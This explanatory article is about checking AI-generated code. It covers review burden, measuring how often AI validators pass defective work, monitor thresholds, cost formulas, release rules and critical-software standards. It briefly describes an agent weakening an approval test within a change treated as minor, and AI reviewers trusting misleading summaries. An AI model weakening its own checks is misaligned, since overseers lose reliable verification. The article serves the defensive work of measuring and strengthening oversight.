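Review also takes effort that productivity figures can miss. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, distinguishes oversight, the work of checking and repairing AI output, from overload, the mental strain of sifting through AI suggestions. The column draws on eight sources from summer 2025, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners. Seven of the eight discuss oversight, but only two discuss overload. Gəruslu presents no measurements, and the curves that show hidden burdens reducing productivity are explicitly conceptual, so the column is useful for naming the problem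 but not for estimating its size.

AI reviewers don't clearly reduce the load on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that they remove the difficulties with volume, although teams with more changes to review may be quicker to adopt them. Someone also has to read the AI reviewer's comments, and 89% of the developers in that study check whether those comments are valid.

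The critics' best argument, to my mind, is about reuse.

A reviewer who spots the missing approval stops one bad change. If the reviewer uses that time to write the approval rule into the specification and add a test with a $600 refund, every later change has to pass that test. The interviews in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* describe a shift in this direction, with people inspecting finished code less and putting more effort into architecture, context and long-term maintenance.

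Defenders of review reply that it can be selective. Half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* already require extra human review for high-risk changes, and a quarter of those in *Level Up!* use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. Suppose a team used to read all of its 100 changes a week and now produces 300, of which 15 affect payments. If people read only those 15 and spend the same total time on review, they have more than six times as long for each change as before.

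The critics seem to be right about reading everything, since people at the company that He and colleagues studied had stopped doing so within a year of the target. But that doesn't justify leaving the refund code unread. Specifications and tests also depend on someone who knows the unwritten rules, and a second person can review five lines of acceptance criteria much faster than 500 lines of code. Selective review requires a team to know which changes are risky, which is a separate problem.

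### What makes a review real

A real review of the refund change would cover only that change and answer one question, whether a refund above $500 can go through without a manager's approval. The reviewer would receive the raw test output and the relevant rows of the payments table, submit a $600 refund in a test copy of the shop, and write down a verdict before opening the AI reviewer's report. The evidence for these practices is uneven.

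The evidence is strongest for keeping changes small, though all of it is observational. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which comments on larger changes were less often useful, and their own AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger changes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of developers said that large or multi-file changes were hard to review. None of this work tested whether reviewers find more when a large change is split up.

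Asking a specific question worked well on models in the Vagabond Research experiment, which had no human reviewers. A question about refunds above $500 would plausibly help a person too, but it would also draw attention away from the rest of the change, much as the AI-generated reviews did.

Attaching evidence is sensible, but whether it helps find defects is largely untested. The form of the evidence probably matters, because test output and database rows are harder to get wrong than a paragraph about them. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted a misleading description of the change, and a person could make the same mistake with an agent's summary.

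None of these studies compares people who ran a feature with people who only read its code. The argument for running it rests on cases such as Meiklejohn's black banner. Running a feature also takes little effort when it has a screen and a button, but rather more when it is a scheduler that malfunctions only when two copies are running.

The experiment with 29 developers indirectly supports withholding the AI's verdict, because their attention followed the AI-generated review. Developers may not welcome this, though. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar Sweden in which developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. That experiment measured their preferences, not how many defects they found. A team can show developers the AI's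 review once they have recorded their own verdict. The review is still useful, since the best agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had already missed.

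## Measuring a validator and deciding which components need more

Selective review works only if a team knows which changes could do serious harm and how many defects its validator misses. The team can then decide whether another check is worth adding and make that decision part of its release rule.

### Ranking the components

A component's rank depends on how much harm a shipped defect would do, whether the harm could be undone, and how soon somebody would notice. A misspelled label on the shop's refund button does little harm, takes minutes to correct, and is visible to every customer. The missing approval check in the refund code lets the shop pay out money it may never recover, and the defect may go unnoticed because ordinary refunds still look normal.

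Access-control code, which decides who may see or do what, is similar. People will complain the same day if they lose access they need, but they may never mention gaining access they shouldn't have. If they have read customer records, that disclosure can't be undone.

For a rough estimate of the loss, multiply the harm per day by the number of days before someone notices, then add the cost of putting things right. Suppose the misspelled label costs $5 a day in lost custom, someone reports it after two days, and the correction takes $40 of a developer's time. The loss is $50. Suppose the faulty refund code pays out $2,000 a month that a manager would have refused, nobody notices for six months, and tracing the payments takes $3,000 of work. That loss is $15,000. (Both estimates are illustrative.)

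Detecting a defect sooner can reduce the loss as much as adding another check before release. If a script compared payments with approvals every night, the refund defect would probably last a day and cost about $70 in wrong payments, plus the repair. But a nightly script can't prevent damage that happens all at once, such as a single $90,000 refund.

A script like this needs protection itself. NASA's software assurance standard treats software as safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, but also if it controls a hazard, limits the damage, or detects a dangerous state and responds to it. By the same reasoning, the nightly comparison, the refund tests and the validator's instructions should be rated as critical as the refund code. Otherwise an agent could weaken the approval test in a change that everyone treats as minor.

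A component's type is only a rough guide to its rank. A label that gives the unit of a medicine's dose is critical, and so is a small function that the payment code calls. A change that touches several components should take the highest rank among them.

### Measuring the false-pass rate on known defects

To measure how often the validator passes defective work, the team gives it work with known defects, under the same conditions as real work, and counts the passes. The defects can be past bugs, planted faults, or errors the generator is known to have made.

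Past bugs are easy to replay. The team restores the code to its state before the fix and submits the faulty change again. It withholds the later project history, where an agent could find the answer. These bugs are real, but they include only those somebody noticed, and people rather than agents may have written many of them.

A mutation testing tool can easily produce thousands of planted faults, which are a good way to find a validator's blind spots. If someone removes the approval check from the refund code and the validator still passes it, the team knows the validator can miss a missing check. But planted faults can make the validator look better than it is. Each is usually one small change to working code, so it tends to conflict with the code, comments and tests around it, which makes it easier to catch. An agent that misreads a requirement may repeat the misreading in all of them,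 leaving no conflict for the validator to detect.

In the earlier example with two kinds of defect, the validator passed 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones, and a quarter of the real defects were subtle. Suppose the team plants 60 faults, but only 6 of them are subtle. The validator passes about 11 of the planted faults, or 18%, although it passes 30% of real defects. The team would conclude that 4.5% of its passed work is defective, when the true share is 7.3%.

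Testing the validator on the generator's own confirmed errors avoids this problem. Han argues that the test has to use these errors, because the danger lies in errors that the generator tends to make and the validator tends to miss. Han also cites research in which stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect, so planted faults may become more misleading as generators improve.

The test should also present errors the way the validator normally receives them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output that they could catch when those errors came from outside. It measured a 41.4% shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. A team that relies on self-checks should therefore test them in the conversation where the generator wrote the code, not in a new one.

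The known errors used to measure a validator must include some that it did not find. If they all come from its own rejections, it will catch most of them again and appear nearly perfect. Incidents, hidden tests and audits are better sources. The most reliable method is to have people examine a random sample of changes before the validator sees them, but this is expensive. In an illustrative case where 20% of changes are defective and reviewers find 60% of the defects, they have to examine 500 changes to collect 60 defects, which costs $50,000 at $100 a review. Most teams will have to build up their collection gradually and, until it is large enough, treat detection rates measured on planted faults as optimistic.

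### What a small number of defects can show

Suppose the validator catches all 60 known defects. By the earlier formula for randomly chosen tests, a validator with a miss rate of 4.9% would do this only 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out miss rates above 4.9% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be almost that high.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. When a validator misses none of n defects, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 5% for 60 defects. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 defects without a miss.

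The rule assumes that the known defects resemble a random sample of future defects. It also applies separately to each kind of defect. If only 20 of the 60 involve access control, catching all 20 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14% for access control.

If the validator misses 18 of the 60, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 43%. In the 1,000-change example, 5 to 10% of the passed work could therefore be defective.

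The team should run the validator on correct work too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to violate its requirements, and warns that more elaborate prompts can make them more critical of it. A new prompt that reduces false passes may just make the validator reject more work of every kind, and the team can discover this only by testing it on both correct and faulty work.

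### Two verdicts on each defect

A single verdict on each defect is enough to estimate the false-pass rate. A second verdict shows whether the validator keeps missing the same defects. Let a be the share of all verdicts that are passes and m_2 the share of defects that pass both times. Rearranging the earlier formula for two checks gives the correlation:

ρ = (m_2 − a²) / (a·(1 − a))

Suppose the validator judges each of 60 defects twice and passes 9 of them both times, 18 once and 33 never (illustrative figures). It has passed a defect in 36 of 120 verdicts, so a is 30%, and m_2 is 9/60, or 15%. The correlation is (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.29. If the misses were independent, the validator would have passed only about 5 defects twice.

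In one of Han's simulations, with 4,000 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, the estimate from two verdicts was 0.27. With 60 defects the estimate is much less precise, and the 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.03 to 0.54. Han suggests adding more checks if the correlation is small, and changing the model or the source of evidence if it is large. A team with 60 defects can follow that advice only when the estimate is very low or very high.

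Identifying a blind spot takes many more verdicts. When Han simulated five verdicts per defect, defects that the validator always passes looked almost the same as those it passes 97% of the time. The difference became clear with 50 verdicts.

If the second check is a different validator, the team should record what share of the first validator's misses it catches. That share is usually lower than the second validator's catch rate on all defects, and the estimate is based on few cases. A second validator that catches 9 of 18 missed defects might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70% on such defects.

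### Auditing passed work

Testing a validator on known defects can't reveal kinds of failure that the team has never encountered. To look for those, someone has to thoroughly examine a random sample of passed changes. If the auditors pick changes that look suspicious, they may find more defects, but they can't estimate what share of all passed changes are defective. A team can still sample critical components more heavily, as long as it calculates a separate defect rate for each component.

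An audit that finds no defects is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose auditors examine 60 of the 820 passed changes in the example and can find 60% of the defects in them. If 7.3% of the passed changes are defective, the auditors still have about a 7% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, a clean result means that at most about 5% of passed changes have defects the auditors can find, or about 8% have defects of any kind once the ones they miss are included.

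### What E-valuator controls

Some validators return a score rather than a verdict, so the team has to decide which scores should stop the work. This is harder when a model scores an agent's run after every step, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator to keep false alarms below a limit that the user sets.

The method uses some past runs with known outcomes to learn how to estimate how many times more likely a series of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. It calculates this ratio at every step of the remaining successful runs and records each run's highest value. It then sets a threshold above nearly all of these peaks and flags any later run whose ratio exceeds it. Because the threshold is based on peaks, the limit on false alarms holds however many steps a run takes.

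The guarantee limits how many successful runs the method wrongly flags, but not how many failed runs it fails to flag. In one test on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with false alarms limited to 40%, the method flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failed ones, so it missed 22% of the failures. A team worried about false passes should therefore not treat an unflagged run as verified.

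Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that a user can reverse the test to limit missed failures instead. The reversed test would accept a run only when its scores looked sufficiently unlike those of known failures, so the team would need a collection of failed runs. It would need at least 59 of them to limit missed failures to 5% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

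Both guarantees hold only if new runs resemble the past runs used to set the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering, but not on code.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents

A further check on passed work pays for itself when

q·c·L > C + F

Here q is the share of passed work that is defective, c is the share of those defects that the check catches, and L is the average loss from a shipped defect. C is the cost of checking one change, and F is what the check's false rejections cost per change, on average.

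The table applies this formula to the 820 passed changes, assuming for now that the further checks reject no correct work.

| Further check (illustrative) | Cost per change | Defective share before the check | Share of those defects caught | Pays if a shipped defect costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $100 | 7.3% | 60% | about $2,300 |
| Second automated check | $2 | 7.3% | 20% | about $140 |
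| Human review after the second automated check | $100 | 5.9% | 60% | about $2,800 |

The second automated check catches 12 of the 60 defective changes, leaving 48 among 808, or 5.9%. Human review then has fewer defects to find, so it pays only if each shipped defect costs more. At $2,500 per shipped defect, human review would pay on its own but not after the $2 check. The last row assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of the remaining defects. If those defects are harder to find and reviewers catch only half, the break-even loss rises to about $3,400.

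False rejections can change the result for cheap checks. If the second automated check also rejects 5% of the 760 correct changes, and each false rejection costs $20 of someone's time to resolve, that adds about $0.93 per change. This is nearly half the cost of the check itself, and it raises the break-even loss from about $140 to $200.

Errors in measuring the validator also affect the decision. The planted faults gave an estimate that 4.5% of passed work is defective, at which human review would appear to pay only if each defect costs more than about $3,700. The true break-even point is $2,300, so a team using that estimate would leave a component without review even if its defects cost $3,000 each. With the better generator from the earlier example, only 1.6% of passed work is defective, and human review pays only if each defect costs more than about $10,000.

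Neither further check is worth its cost for the text label, where the loss is $50. The $2 check would save about $0.73 per change on average, so the team should release label changes once they pass the first validator.

For the refund code, where the loss is $15,000, the second automated check and the human review after it are both worthwhile. The check saves about $220 per change, and the review saves about $535 and costs $100. Even a second reviewer who caught only 30% of the errors the first one missed would be slightly worthwhile, since that reviewer breaks even at a loss of about $13,500.

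### Where the calculation breaks down

Average loss is a poor guide to a component whose defects are usually cheap but occasionally disastrous. Suppose most defects in the access-control code cost $500, but one in 1,000 exposes every customer's account and costs $5 million. The average loss is about $5,500, so human review pays. If the disaster happens once in 10,000 defects instead, the average is about $1,000 and review doesn't pay. No ordinary team has enough records to tell these two rates apart. When the worst plausible loss could ruin the company, the team should require human review whatever the average is.

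The formula also assumes that a check catches defects that cause large losses as often as those that cause small ones. In the 2024 experiment with AI-generated reviews, developers found more low-severity problems but did not find more high-severity ones. Multiplying the number of extra problems they found by the average loss would overstate the benefit.

The $100 price of a review assumes that the team can always get another one. If reviewers have time for only 40 of the 820 changes, reviewing one change means giving up the benefit of reviewing another. The team should then estimate how much loss an hour of review would prevent on each change, and start with the highest. If the critical changes alone need more time than the reviewers have, the team should slow the flow of those changes, because hurried reviewers will probably miss more.

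Defects that nobody ever discovers are the hardest to allow for because they are missing from both the known defects and the records of past losses. The team will therefore probably underestimate both the defective share and the loss. It can roughly estimate how many defects remain by having two auditors examine the same changes separately. Suppose one finds 8 defects and the other finds 9, with 6 in common. The second auditor found three-quarters of the first one's defects, which suggests that those 9 are about three-quarters of a total of 12, one more than the 11 they found between them. This estimate assumes that the auditors' misses are independent. If both overlook the same kinds of defect, the true number is higher, and the team can't tell this from the counts.

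### What standards for critical software require

Organisations that build critical software usually decide in advance which projects need independent checking. In *independent verification and validation*, a separate organisation checks whether software meets its specification and serves its purpose. NASA's *SWE-141* requires this for the agency's most important projects, including human spaceflight and those that cost more than $1 billion. It also covers some smaller projects with important payloads, and senior officials can add others. A project that qualifies but receives no central funding must pay for the work itself or obtain a formal waiver.

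NASA's definition of independence has three parts. The people who check the software must not have helped develop it. They must report to a different chain of command and choose their own scope, methods and schedule. The developers must not control their budget. By this definition, a reviewing agent that the development team configures, schedules and pays for is not independent, even if it uses a different company's model.

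This kind of independence protects the checkers from pressure and from attachment to their own work. It doesn't guarantee that their misses are independent, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. NASA also wants the checking to start no later than the review of the system's requirements. A missing approval rule would be much easier to correct at that stage than after release.

The engineering association IEEE takes a similar approach to ranking. *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (IEEE, 2016) sets minimum checking tasks for each of four integrity levels, and the current edition (IEEE, 2025) still varies its requirements by level.

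The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is more directly relevant to a shop that handles payment cards. It requires a review of custom software for security vulnerabilities before release. If people do the review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author. Someone accountable for releases, who is neither the author nor the reviewer, must also approve the result as management, so a manually reviewed change involves at least three people. The standard's guidance describes code review as tiring and recommends small amounts of code, reviewers who know the application, and attention to their workload.

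The rule about a separate reviewer applies only to manual reviews. The standard also permits automated review, and its review requirements don't include measuring how many vulnerabilities an automated reviewer misses. A company could therefore satisfy them with a validator that has a high false-pass rate. The standard's audits don't establish how many passed changes are defective, because the assessor examines records of past changes to confirm that someone reviewed them.

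### Writing the release rule

With a written release rule, people don't have to decide what counts as a pass while a deadline approaches. The table shows an example rule for the two components.

| | Text label | Refund code |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks | First validator | First validator, second automated check and human review |
| Evidence with each pass | Test output for the latest commit, and a screenshot | Test output for the latest commit, the result of a $600 test refund, the matching rows of the payments table, and the reviewer's written verdict |
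| If a check did not run | Release the change, marked "not checked", and run the check later | Do not release the change |
| Who may override a rejection | Any developer on the team | A named person who neither wrote nor reviewed the change |

The evidence for a pass should let someone else confirm it without trusting the validator's summary. It should record the exact version of the code, the commands the validator ran, their raw output and the number of skipped tests. It should also record the validator's model and prompt, so the team can find every affected pass if it later discovers a fault in the validator.

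A check can fail to run because of a timeout, a crashed test server or an agent that stops early. The rule must not allow a program to count any of these as a pass. In an emergency, the person with authority to override may still release the change, but should record the reason and a date for completing the missing check. For payment systems, the PCI Security Standards Council also requires a documented procedure for returning to a secure state if a change fails. A team should test such a procedure before an actual failure.

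The rule also has to cover reruns of the validator on unchanged code. If a single pass is enough for approval, reruns increase false passes. With a false-pass rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts, about 45% of defective changes would pass at least once in two runs. A rerun should therefore replace an earlier rejection only if the validator malfunctioned. Anyone who thinks the rejection was wrong should use the override procedure.

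The team needs to measure the validator again whenever its model or prompt changes, even if the change looks like an improvement. It should also do so after a major change to the codebase or after replacing the generator, because a new generator may make different errors. Once the collection exists, repeating the test costs only $240 for two verdicts on each of 60 defects, at $2 per verdict. But if the team adjusts the prompt until the validator catches all 60, the result no longer indicates how it will perform on new defects. The team should therefore keep some known defects out of the tuning and use only those for the final measurement.
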